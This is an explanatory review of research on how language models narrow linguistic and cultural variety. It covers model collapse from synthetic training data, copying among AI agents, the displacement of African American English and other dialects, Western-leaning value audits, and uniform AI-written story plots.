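In iterated learning, each learner learns from the previous learner's output, usually with some expectations of their own. For example, a learner might hear 20 examples but start with expectations that count as five more, one of form A and four of form B. If 70 percent of the examples use A, the learner will use it (14 + 1)/25, or 60 percent, of the time. The next learner, with the same expectations, will use A 52 percent of the time on average, and the one after that about 46 percent.

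In this form of attraction, A's share moves along the chain toward 20 percent, the share the learners initially expected. Guo and colleagues cite a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that chains of learners converge on their initial expectations when each learner combines those expectations with evidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs.

### Model collapse

A similar chain can form when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. The resulting loss of rare material is called model collapse, and it can happen even if each model is unbiased. If a form appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, a sample of 1,000 sentences will miss it about 37 percent of the time. A model trained from scratch on only a sample that missed the form would have no examples of it to learn from.

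The position paper *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) applies this concern to variety within languages. In earlier machine translation experiments, Vanmassenhove and her colleagues found that systems translating "president" into French overused the masculine *président*, and that the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared from their output. French needs that form to refer to a group of female presidents, so losing it removes a distinction as well as a stylistic option.

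Whether a chain collapses depends partly on what developers do with the older data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, review proofs for a simple case in which each model fits a bell curve to its data. The curve's spread eventually shrinks to zero if each generation's output replaces the previous data, but it stabilizes on average if developers add the output to a growing pool that still contains the original human data. By the formula they quote for the growing pool, about 84 percent of the original variance remains with ten samples per generation and 98 percent with 100.

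Adding each new batch to the pool works better than replacing the old data because the original examples stay in the pool and each new batch is a smaller share of it. By the tenth round, a batch makes up only one-eleventh of the pool, so its random errors change the training data much less than they would if the next model were trained on that batch alone.

This protection fails if developers filter the output in a biased way. Qiao and colleagues prove that when developers keep only the samples closest to some target, variety shrinks toward zero even in a growing pool, though more slowly than when new data replace the old. Each addition shifts the pool in the same direction, and human data make up an ever smaller share of it. They are mainly concerned with institutions such as hospitals, which can check synthetic data only against their own partial records. A filter that scored text by its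 resemblance to standard American English could affect a dialect in the same way.

Researchers disagree about how much synthetic data a model can tolerate. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough. *Context Collapse* (2026), however, describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

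*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of large-scale training and found that synthetic data did not necessarily make a model worse. Most of the benefits came from rephrasing existing text. Textbook-style synthetic text often hurt performance, even when mixed with plenty of natural text.

These results partly concern different outcomes. A proof that improvement stops does not show that rare forms disappear, and a model can predict text well on average while losing a dialect that makes up a tiny part of the test data.

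### Ten generations of self-training

Guo and colleagues looked more closely at which parts of language disappear. They started with 50,000 human-written passages and two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 new passages, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model. The new text always replaced the old, so the experiment tested the harsher arrangement.

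Rare constructions lost the most variety. In the LLaMA-2 runs, the rarest quarter of 50 English sentence constructions kept 32 percent of its original entropy, a measure of variety, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43 percent. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but the far more common "went" mostly survived. Regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish.

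The researchers trained models on all of the text, a random 70 percent of it, or the 70 percent that a larger model scored highest for how well its content could be understood and summarized. They then measured whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures. With all the text, this correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell to 0.31. Random selection did not prevent the fall, but selecting by score kept the correlation at 0.48 and reduced the loss of irregular verbs to 15 percent.

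This result is compatible with Qiao and colleagues' proof, because a filter that selects for clear communication can preserve useful structure even though one that selects for closeness to a narrow target removes variety. Guo and colleagues did not test how their filter would affect a minority dialect. They measured sentence constructions only in English, and both of their models date from 2023.

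The sampling method may explain part of the loss. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling, which at each step draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent. If a dialect form begins with a token that has a 3 percent chance, and more likely tokens account for 95 percent, the model can never produce that form in that context.

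One of their measures does not support the conclusion they draw from it. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α. Guo and colleagues report that α fell from 1.07 to 0.82 and interpret this as narrowing, but a lower exponent means a flatter distribution. The most common word is about 138 times as frequent as the hundredth when α is 1.07, but only about 44 times as frequent when α is 0.82. Sharpening a power law with a temperature of 0.8 would instead raise the exponent from 1.07 to about 1.34. A model could drop the rarest words and use the rest more evenly, but the exponent alone would not show this. The losses of constructions and irregular verbs are better evidence of narrowing.

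### Loops between images and captions

Output can also narrow without any retraining. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a text prompt, had another describe the picture in at most 50 words, and used the description as the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 rounds on each of 100 varied prompts, at each of seven temperatures.

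One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, changed to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Many other runs reached lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals or palatial interiors. The study's term for these results is "visual elevator music". Raising the captioning model's temperature made successive descriptions vary more but did not prevent the convergence. In further tests with 16 pairs of models, the choice of captioning model explained about 14 percent of the variation in how much descriptions changed from round to round, while the choice of image generator explained almost none.

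Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 clusters, but this is only a rough count of the motifs. Pooling results cannot reduce the number of distinct motifs, yet their method found between 14 and 20 clusters at individual temperatures and only 12 in the pooled set. Some clusters, such as domestic scenes and food, were also broad.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports another experiment in which the loop settled quickly. The similarity between consecutive images was generally above 0.75 from the second round on, where 1 means an exact match on the measure used. This shows that each run stabilized, but not that different runs converged on the same result.

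The short captions probably speed up the drift, because any detail a caption omits is unavailable to the next picture. Hintze and colleagues also asked for "vivid, artistic" descriptions, which may have encouraged dramatic scenes. The loop had no access to the original prompt and no preferred style to return to, much like writers with a λ of 1. An artist could interrupt the drift by rejecting a picture or restoring a missing detail. The experiment shows a pull toward generic images, but it did not track any minority visual tradition, so it does not measure the effect on a particular cultural form.

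### How AI agents copy one another

Language models also copy from text that other models have just written. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), later published in *Science Advances*. In most runs, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents were shown their last five encounters but were not told that they belonged to a larger group.

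Every group settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 took about as long, which suggests that drift was not the cause, since it is slower in larger populations.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In one test with the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 at first chose each about half the time, yet groups favored M. The bias appeared once the agents had a history of earlier rounds. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, returned to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q only 45 percent of the time. An audit that tests a model one answer at a time would miss such a bias.

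The researchers then added agents that always used the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. A small minority that never switches can therefore prevail, but only if the model does not strongly favor the established form.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognize the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. Flint Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that models shown the instructions interpreted them as describing a game with one partner. If each agent had kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have stuck to different letters. Prior knowledge also does not easily explain why committed minorities could reverse a settled convention.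 The reply makes memorization a less likely explanation, but the agents earned points for agreeing, unlike most writers choosing between two dialect forms.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, measured copying outside a game. They examined 17 pairs of competing forms, including near-synonyms and ways of writing numbers, on pages where AI agents could see earlier text by others. If a share ρ of the visible examples used form A, the probability that an agent wrote A was approximately

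P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB) × ρ

Here ρ is a share of visible text, not the personalization setting in Thejaswi and colleagues' model. The constant μA (mu) is the probability of writing A when every visible example uses B, and μB is the reverse. De Marzo and colleagues interpret both as the model's own habits. The sum μA + μB averaged 0.09 for terms the agents had coined, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typography such as capital letters. The agents had no earlier habit of using the coined terms, so with those they nearly always copied what they saw.

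Apart from these habits, the agents copied forms roughly in proportion to how often they appeared, with no sign of the strong exaggeration of majorities that conformity requires. The agents also did not become uniform. When the majority on a page differed from the majority in recent text elsewhere, they followed the page 72 percent of the time, so pages were fairly consistent internally but differed from one another. The researchers knew what text was visible but not what each agent read.

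### How habits can remove a form without conformity

The copying rule has a consequence for minority forms that follows from simple algebra. Suppose that each new round of writers sees only the previous round's text. If A's share is x, the next share is μA + (1 − μA − μB)x. The share stops changing when it equals

μA / (μA + μB)

If μA is 0.02 and μB is 0.18, A settles at 10 percent. Starting from 50 percent, it falls to 42 percent after one round, 36 percent after two and 14 percent after ten. A declines because the model slips into B more often than into A, even though nobody in this process favors the majority.

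Under conformity the starting majority wins, but habits pull a form toward the same share wherever it starts. Here, a form that starts at 90 percent falls to 10, and one that starts at 2 percent rises to 10 because the model occasionally produces it unprompted. A form disappears completely only if μA is zero, as it might be for a dialect word the model never uses on its own.

Boundaries between groups can protect a dialect word from conformity, but they protect it less when every region uses a model with the same habits, because all the regions then move toward the same share of each form. The patchwork De Marzo and colleagues observed would also fade if agents kept adding to the same pages for long enough, most quickly for forms where the model's habits are strong.

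Keeping old text slows this process but does not stop it. Suppose each round adds a batch of text as large as the original human data instead of replacing earlier text. With the same habits and A again starting at 50 percent, its share of the pool would be 36 percent after ten rounds, compared with 14 percent under replacement. It would keep falling toward 10 percent, because a growing pool averages out random errors but not a bias that every batch repeats.

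A steady supply of new human writing would change the end point. If people who use A half the time wrote half of every round's text, and the rest came from models copying the previous round, A would settle at about 43 percent. If they wrote only a tenth of each round, it would settle at about 24 percent. Both figures assume people keep using A half the time, even while they read and write with the models.

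## Audits of language models: dialects

A language model can shift text toward the standard variety even when its input is entirely in dialect. Researchers test for this by giving models dialect text and checking whether they continue, answer or rewrite it in the standard form. Much of this work compares African American English (AAE), which has its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers, with Standard American English (SAE).

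### Testing with paired texts

Audits usually present a model with the same content in two dialects. If the model treats the two versions differently, the dialect is the likely cause, provided that nothing else changed in translation. Many researchers create the dialect version with software that applies grammatical rules, turning "She is always studying" into "She always be studying." Others have a language model translate the text. Both methods can produce sentences that no speaker of the dialect would write, and the model being tested may then react to the odd wording instead of the dialect.

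*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) avoids part of this problem by starting from 17,479 real tweets, drawn from a collection that identified likely AAE speakers by location and social network. Google's Gemini translated each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE. Three native speakers rated the naturalness of 2,000 examples.

The researchers asked six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. They kept a tweet only if most of the speakers had rated its back-translation as natural and the model gave both AAE versions the same label. Depending on the model, 13 to 48 percent of these tweets still received a different label in SAE. The filter reduced the disagreement only slightly, which suggests that translation errors explain little of it. However, the filter checks only the AAE versions, so an SAE translation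 that changed a tweet's tone could still pass.

### Continuing a text in African American English

The same audit split each tweet into a beginning and a continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes," five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room."

Across the whole collection, the SAE continuations were more predictable to all six models, even after an AAE beginning. But when the researchers asked the models to pick the best-fitting continuation of an AAE beginning, four chose SAE more than half the time, one was evenly split, and Google's Gemma 3 chose AAE 63 percent of the time.

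These rates depend heavily on the setup. When the researchers split the tweets at a different point, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose AAE 60 percent of the time, up from 40 percent. They attribute the change to missing or repeated words where the two halves met, which made the mismatched option ungrammatical. The difference between the dialects is clearer in a separate test set of 2,000 pairs, where the models matched an SAE beginning 76 to 89 percent of the time but an AAE beginning only 30 to 44 percent.

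To find which features trigger the preference for SAE, the researchers grouped the tweets by the AAE grammar they contained. The strongest trigger in every model was clause-level grammar, especially negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody." Words placed before a verb, such as "done" in "she done finished," also had a fairly strong effect. Auxiliary forms such as "we was" and the habitual "be" in "he be working," which marks a repeated action, had a smaller effect.

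The score behind this ranking combines a model's preference for SAE after AAE beginnings and after SAE beginnings, so it measures a general leaning toward SAE, which isn't quite the same as correcting someone's dialect. Gemma 3 had the highest score of the six models, even though it usually continued AAE with AAE when asked to choose.

The way the researchers made the pairs may also exaggerate the preference. A language model wrote every SAE version, and such text may be especially predictable to other models. The translations also removed features unrelated to dialect, such as stray capital letters and the misspelling in "Hang Upp" in one published example, so the audit partly measures a preference for standard spelling and capitalization.

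### Steering a model toward the dialect

The researchers then tried to reduce the preference with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs without changing its parameters. They first ran each model on 7,000 AAE beginnings and their SAE counterparts and recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each layer, they subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE ones and averaged the differences to get a "dialect direction".

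To find the layers that mattered most, they next added random noise to the model's representation of the AAE features, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and measured how far each restoration moved the model back toward AAE. They then added the dialect direction at the four most influential layers whenever the model ran. The table shows how much each method raised the share of AAE continuations chosen after AAE beginnings.

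| Method | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| An added instruction | 2 to 6 |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 5 to 10 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 6 to 12 |
| Activation steering | 18 to 24 |

Steering changed the models' matching of SAE beginnings by less than three points. After steering, the models still chose SAE after 34 to 50 percent of AAE beginnings.

The comparison is less fair to prompting than it looks, because the added instruction told models to judge only the meaning and disregard dialect-specific wording. A user who wanted AAE would more likely ask for it directly, and the test didn't include such a request. Steering also requires access to a model's internal activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

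Three native AAE speakers from the research team also compared continuations of 200 AAE beginnings without knowing which came from steered models. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect in 73 percent of cases and the unsteered version in 10 percent. They flagged 35 percent of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated or stereotyped AAE, compared with 5 percent of the steered ones. The unsteered models therefore sometimes caricatured AAE, in addition to switching to standard English.

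### Replies, rewrites and translations

Chatbots usually answer a message instead of continuing it. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, had native speakers put 287 requests into six varieties of English, then compared the replies with replies to the same requests in Standard American English. They excluded any wording that a model had copied from the request. On their scale, 0 means the dialect of the request had no effect on the dialect of the reply, and 1 means the replies differed in dialect as much as the requests did.

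Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 for AAE, but between 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling and between 0.12 and 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin, so scores differed even among low-prestige varieties. The near-zero scores for AAE do not necessarily mean that the chatbots cannot write it. When asked to reply in AAE, the open model OLMo 2 7B used AAE features 57 percent as often as authentic texts do, compared with about 1 percent as often when not asked.

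Rewriting affects the user's own words more directly. Navneet and colleagues asked models to make texts "more professional & grammatically correct." The models removed 72 percent of the listed politeness markers from texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, but only 37 percent of the distinctive vocabulary. Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss by 29 percent.

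The overall level of loss is uncertain. The study gives two rates for the "professional" prompt, 12 and 53 percent, and the lower one seems to include texts with no listed markers. All the prompts also asked for better grammar, so a model that changed "discuss about" to "discuss" may have been following instructions, though it still treated the dialect form as an error.

In other languages, models can fail to write in a dialect even when asked to. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) tested 16 models on translation from English into 16 Arabic dialects. Most translated well into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. Several also produced Modern Standard Arabic when the prompt asked for a dialect, although naming the dialect generally helped. GPT-4.1 mini and Jais 2 70B, an Arabic-specialized model, ranked highest.

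The same study found that automatic scoring can hide the problem. One common measure, COMET, tended to give higher scores to text close to Modern Standard Arabic and could not be set to penalize the wrong dialect. Other measures compare a translation with a reference text and can give valid dialect a lower score because it has no fixed spelling. A developer who relied on these scores could choose a model that writes less dialect.

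*Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) surveyed 76 speakers of Bavarian, a group of dialects in southern Germany and Austria, about AI-generated answers. They rated only five of ten answers as containing any dialect. The faults included incorrect Bavarian grammar and invented dialect forms. Speakers from Upper Bavaria gave higher ratings than those from Lower Bavaria, so an answer that sounds right in one region may not in another.

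### Worse answers and harsher judgments

Models also answer questions less accurately when people ask them in a dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used grammatical rules to convert multiple-choice questions into six varieties of English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) had a language model convert questions into AAE. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested newer models on a corrected set of about 1,200 questions that AAE speakers had rewritten in their dialect.

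| Study | Source of the dialect | Model and subject | Correct in SAE | Correct in dialect | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Rules, AAE | GPT-4o mini, general knowledge | 71.5% | 69.2% | 2.3 |
| Pan and colleagues | Rules, Indian English | GPT-4o mini, general knowledge | 71.5% | 68.8% | 2.7 |
| Pan and colleagues | Rules, Singaporean English | GPT-4o mini, general knowledge | 71.5% | 68.7% | 2.8 |
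| Zhou and colleagues | Language model, AAE | GPT-4 Turbo, social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 14.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Language model, AAE | GPT-4 Turbo, logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 1.8 |
| Yang | AAE speakers | GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |

The conversion to AAE may explain part of the 14-point drop, because it may have changed the meaning of some questions. When Zhou and colleagues converted the AAE questions back into SAE, about 94 percent kept their meaning. Yang's results are better evidence of what speakers encounter, because people wrote the AAE text. All eight models in that study were less accurate in AAE, by 1.5 to 5.7 points when they reasoned step by step.

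Pan and colleagues also report accuracy drops of up to about 20 points, but only among questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE. Accuracy on that subset can only fall, and a model that often guesses will lose some correct answers after any rewording. Google's small Gemma 2B lost 21.6 points on this measure when the general-knowledge questions were in Singaporean English, yet its accuracy on all the questions was 34.1 percent in both varieties.

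Zhou and colleagues found that all seven models they tested gave simpler explanations in response to AAE questions, as measured by sentence length and syllables per word. The user had not asked for simpler wording, though it is not necessarily worse.

Worse service to dialect speakers is different from flattening, since a model could misunderstand AAE and still reply in it, or understand it perfectly and reply only in SAE. But people who get better answers in standard English have a reason to switch to it, and if they switch often enough, they may use their dialect less. Accuracy tests cannot show whether this happens.

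Harsher judgments of dialect could create similar pressure. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 AAE tweets and human-written SAE versions on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models generally rated the SAE version more favorably when given one tweet at a time, and the gap usually widened when they were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average standardized difference grew by 52 percent.

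Side-by-side comparison matters because employers and schools may use models to rank applications or essays. Developers also compare answers during preference training, and Kou and colleagues cite evidence that reward models disfavor AAE. However, other versions of Llama did not consistently show the amplification. When Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score, the gap narrowed for some traits and widened for others.

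### What dialect speakers want

Speakers of a dialect may prefer replies in standard English. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky et al., 2025) had 498 speakers of African American English (AAE) answer difficult questions about short videos with suggestions from two simulated AI assistants, one using AAE and the other Standard American English (SAE). Participants accepted more suggestions from the SAE assistant, trusted it more and preferred it overall. They had not asked for either dialect, so the experiment shows how people react to unrequested imitation, not to a dialect they chose.

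Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*. Choice was important to many of them, and respondents mostly wanted either standard English or an option to switch. They favored standard English for completing emails but were more open to automatic adaptation in text messages.

In a second part of the study, 228 Black Americans judged passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On average, they found the models' AAE at least as authentic as transcribed speech, and they generally did not find it mocking. However, one annotator strongly agreed that a passage full of spellings such as "dat" and "tuh" sounded like mockery. Annotators also saw more AAE features in GPT-4o mini's continuations than in the real interviews, which could mean that the model overdid the dialect.

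Speakers of other varieties also seem to prefer that assistants use dialect lightly. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English compared assistant replies in a lighter dialect with versions closer to how users write. They preferred the lighter version in 99 percent of the Irish comparisons but only 53 percent of the Indian ones. Some speakers called the heavier version too informal for an assistant. The test did not include a fully standard reply, so it doesn't show whether they would have preferred no dialect at all.

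*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Respondents were more interested in tools that understand dialect, especially spoken dialect, than in tools that produce it. A chatbot that understood Bavarian and answered in standard German might therefore suit many of them.

People who accept replies in standard English may not want their own words changed. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of Black users of AI writing tools, as evidence that such corrections can be hurtful. A stated preference for standard English may also partly reflect outside pressure. Sandoval and colleagues point out that discrimination at work and in school gives Black Americans reason to avoid AAE outside personal settings.

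## Audits of language models: values and stories

A chatbot's reply can match a user's dialect and still express values that are uncommon where the user lives. Researchers test for this by asking models questions from international opinion polls and comparing their answers with those of people in different countries. Studying stories requires other methods, because two stories can have the same plot even if they have no sentences in common.

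### Placing a model on a map of values

Many audits draw on the World Values Survey, a long-running study of values across countries. They often use ten questions, on subjects such as national pride, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, and combine the answers into two scores. One score runs from traditional values, which stress religion and obedience to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, gender equality and participation. The two scores give each country a position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map.

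Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models to estimate what share of adults in each of 40 countries would choose each option for each question. They averaged ten such estimates, converted the averages into the two scores and measured the straight-line distance to the country's surveyed position. If a model places a country 0.3 units too high on one score and 0.4 too high on the other, its error is 0.5.

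This method hides disagreement within a country. If half the population chooses 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half chooses 10, the average is 5.5, the same as if half had chosen 5 and half had chosen 6. A model can therefore match a country's position on the map while misrepresenting its minorities.

### The Western lean

In the best-known early result, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a map of the cultural values of 107 countries. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* reported that the models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), naming a nationality in the prompt improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries in the later versions, but did not entirely remove the Western default.

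Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models, including four from China and one built for Arabic speakers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including all four Chinese models, landed in the self-expression half. This result is less specific than Tao and colleagues' because that half includes many countries, but it suggests that the tendency toward self-expression values is not limited to models from American developers.

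Daryani and colleagues tested newer models, first asking about "a population of adults" and then naming each country.

| Model | Error, no country named | Error, country named | Shift toward self-expression, country named | Years behind latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.5 |
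| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 4.7 |

The average country is 0.40 units from the center of the map, so without a country name, the models did worse than if they had put everyone at the center. Their picture of adults in general is not a world average, but these distances do not show which countries it resembles.

Naming the country removed more than 60 percent of the error, though three of the four models still placed countries too far toward self-expression. Outdated information is an unlikely cause, even though the models' answers often fitted an earlier survey better than the latest one (last column). Nearly all the countries have moved toward self-expression over time, so outdated information would place them too far in the opposite direction.

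When the prompt named a country, the models mostly preserved the differences between countries. In five of eight comparisons (four models on two scores), the spread of countries did not differ significantly from the survey's. The clearest exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose spread on the traditional–secular score was 65 percent of the survey's.

Average error also varied by country, from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors. Japan produces a great deal of online text, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

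The models were worse at reproducing change. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, they typically reproduced between 45 and 68 percent of the movement. In six other countries, values had reversed direction, and the four models produced a sharp turn at least half the real size in only four of the 24 model-country pairs.

### How stable are the answers?

A model may answer the same survey question differently when the wording changes, which makes its position on the map uncertain. Nguyen and Ahmad measured this by asking each question in 30 ways, with ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They also repeated one version ten times to measure random variation. They then added the two kinds of variation and divided the sum by the spread between models:

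noise-to-signal ratio = (random variation + wording variation) / spread between models

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question, or 42 percent. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the study's map, a distance comparable to that between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. The map uses a larger scale than Daryani and colleagues' map.

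Some of the instability was minor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings, but its answers typically varied by only about one point on a ten-point scale.

The ratio also tests whether researchers can tell models apart, not whether the models lean the same way. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the spread between them would be close to zero, and even slight noise would push the ratio above 1. This helps explain how Nguyen and Ahmad could confirm the general lean while rejecting precise claims about individual models.

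Refusals are harder to deal with because they can remove the questions that best show which countries a model resembles. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions, and attitudes to these subjects differ greatly between countries.

Researchers can reduce some of these problems. Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages instead of single answers, and cite a test in which rewording the prompt barely changed such estimates (correlations above 0.96). The order of the options can also affect a model's choice, so Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked each two-option question in both orders and averaged the results.

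However, asking for percentages changes what the audit measures. A model might estimate Thai opinion correctly and still give a Thai user advice based on American assumptions.

### Answers in English and Chinese

Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, even when testing models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, compared languages by giving psychological tests in English and Chinese to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They collected 100 answers per test in each language, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025).

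Some tests measured whether a model put the individual or the group first. In one example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, the model chose between diagrams of overlapping circles, where more overlap meant a closer bond with family or colleagues. Other tests measured whether a model explained someone's behavior by personality (which psychologists call an analytic style) or by the situation (a holistic style).

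Both models were more independent and analytic in English, and more interdependent and holistic in Chinese. The difference also affected their practical advice. When asked in Chinese to choose a slogan for an insurance company, GPT was more likely to recommend one about the customer's family than one about the customer alone. Telling the models in English to "assume the role of a Chinese person" also shifted their answers toward the Chinese pattern.

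These results count against a single global default. The default seems to depend partly on which outlook is common in text in the language of the prompt. If GPT simply defaulted to American values and ERNIE to Chinese ones, each model's answers would have reflected the same values in both languages.

This leaves a problem for people who use English as a second language, or whose country has its own variety of English. Zhang warns that users in Singapore and Malaysia may absorb individualist values from English answers without noticing. The same could happen to Nigerian or Indian users, but an experiment comparing English with Chinese cannot show whether it does. Users could name their culture in the prompt if they realize that the answer would otherwise reflect a different one.

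Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute how robust the language effect is. *Clash of Languages* (2026) also found that answers in a given language had no fixed political lean. Across 14 topics, a gap between two languages on one topic could narrow or reverse on another.

In their review of earlier work, Daryani and colleagues also report that switching languages does not consistently reduce the Western skew. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' result, because an answer in Chinese can be more interdependent than the English one and still differ from what most people in China would say.

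### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

When a model gives an American answer to a question asked in Japanese, it may not have learned the Japanese answer, or it may have learned it but not used it. Veselovsky and colleagues give an example of the second case. Asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When the question specified Japan, it answered green.

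Researchers gave seven models questions with a local option and an American one, such as which of two names is more likely. They asked each question either in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali without naming a country, or in English after a statement such as "I live in Turkey." The models usually chose the local answer more often with the English version, by over 10 percentage points. The gap reached 68 points for Bengali with Aya 8B, even though its developers designed it to be multilingual.

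Larger models had smaller gaps. Gemma 2's gap was 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version and 22 in the 27-billion one. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, also narrowed the gap greatly. The models therefore had much of the relevant knowledge, but the language of the question alone did not bring it out.

Naming the United States also helped with questions in English, so the test does not show that models simply assume every user is American. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of suitable answers rose from 60 to 90 percent for both the United States and France. Part of the gap may therefore reflect general uncertainty about where the user is, which is reasonable for a language spoken in several countries.

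*The Culture Within* (2026) found further signs of cultural knowledge inside models. When a model's internal representations of two countries were similar, people in those countries also tended to answer the World Values Survey similarly. Across 43 countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone.

Naming a country in the prompt brings out this knowledge, but it can also make versions of a story more alike and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues found this when they had five models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories. However, a language model judged the stereotyping, rather than people from the countries concerned.

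Naming the country in the prompt made stories less varied, but activation steering, which also shifted models toward African American English, avoided much of this loss. With Turkish prompts, steering raised Gemma 2 9B's share of local answers from 56 to 70 percent, compared with 91 percent when the prompt named Turkey.

The distinction matters for steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a perspective on request, because a request can bring out only what the model has learned. The error for Thailand stayed large even when the prompt named the country, so better prompting may not be enough to correct it.

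### One plot for 236 countries

A story can express values through its plot as well as through what its characters say. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories. Each prompt asked for a "1500 word potential" story and gave a nationality, such as Norwegian or Angolan.

The local details changed with the country. Norwegian stories had fjords and forest spirits, while Palestinian ones almost always had an olive tree. But the plot was usually the same. Someone lives in or returns to a small community that has lost touch with its traditions, and revives it by organizing an event. In a story for Ghana, the protagonist holds a festival and teaches traditional dances to young people who had been absorbed in their phones. Some Indian protagonists leave their village for an education,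 but many come back.

Burtch's explanation for the spread of the number 42 in code could apply here too. The prompts specified a nationality but no plot, so the model had to supply one. Plots may be less likely than spelling to be flattened toward the dominant style, but only when writers supply their own.

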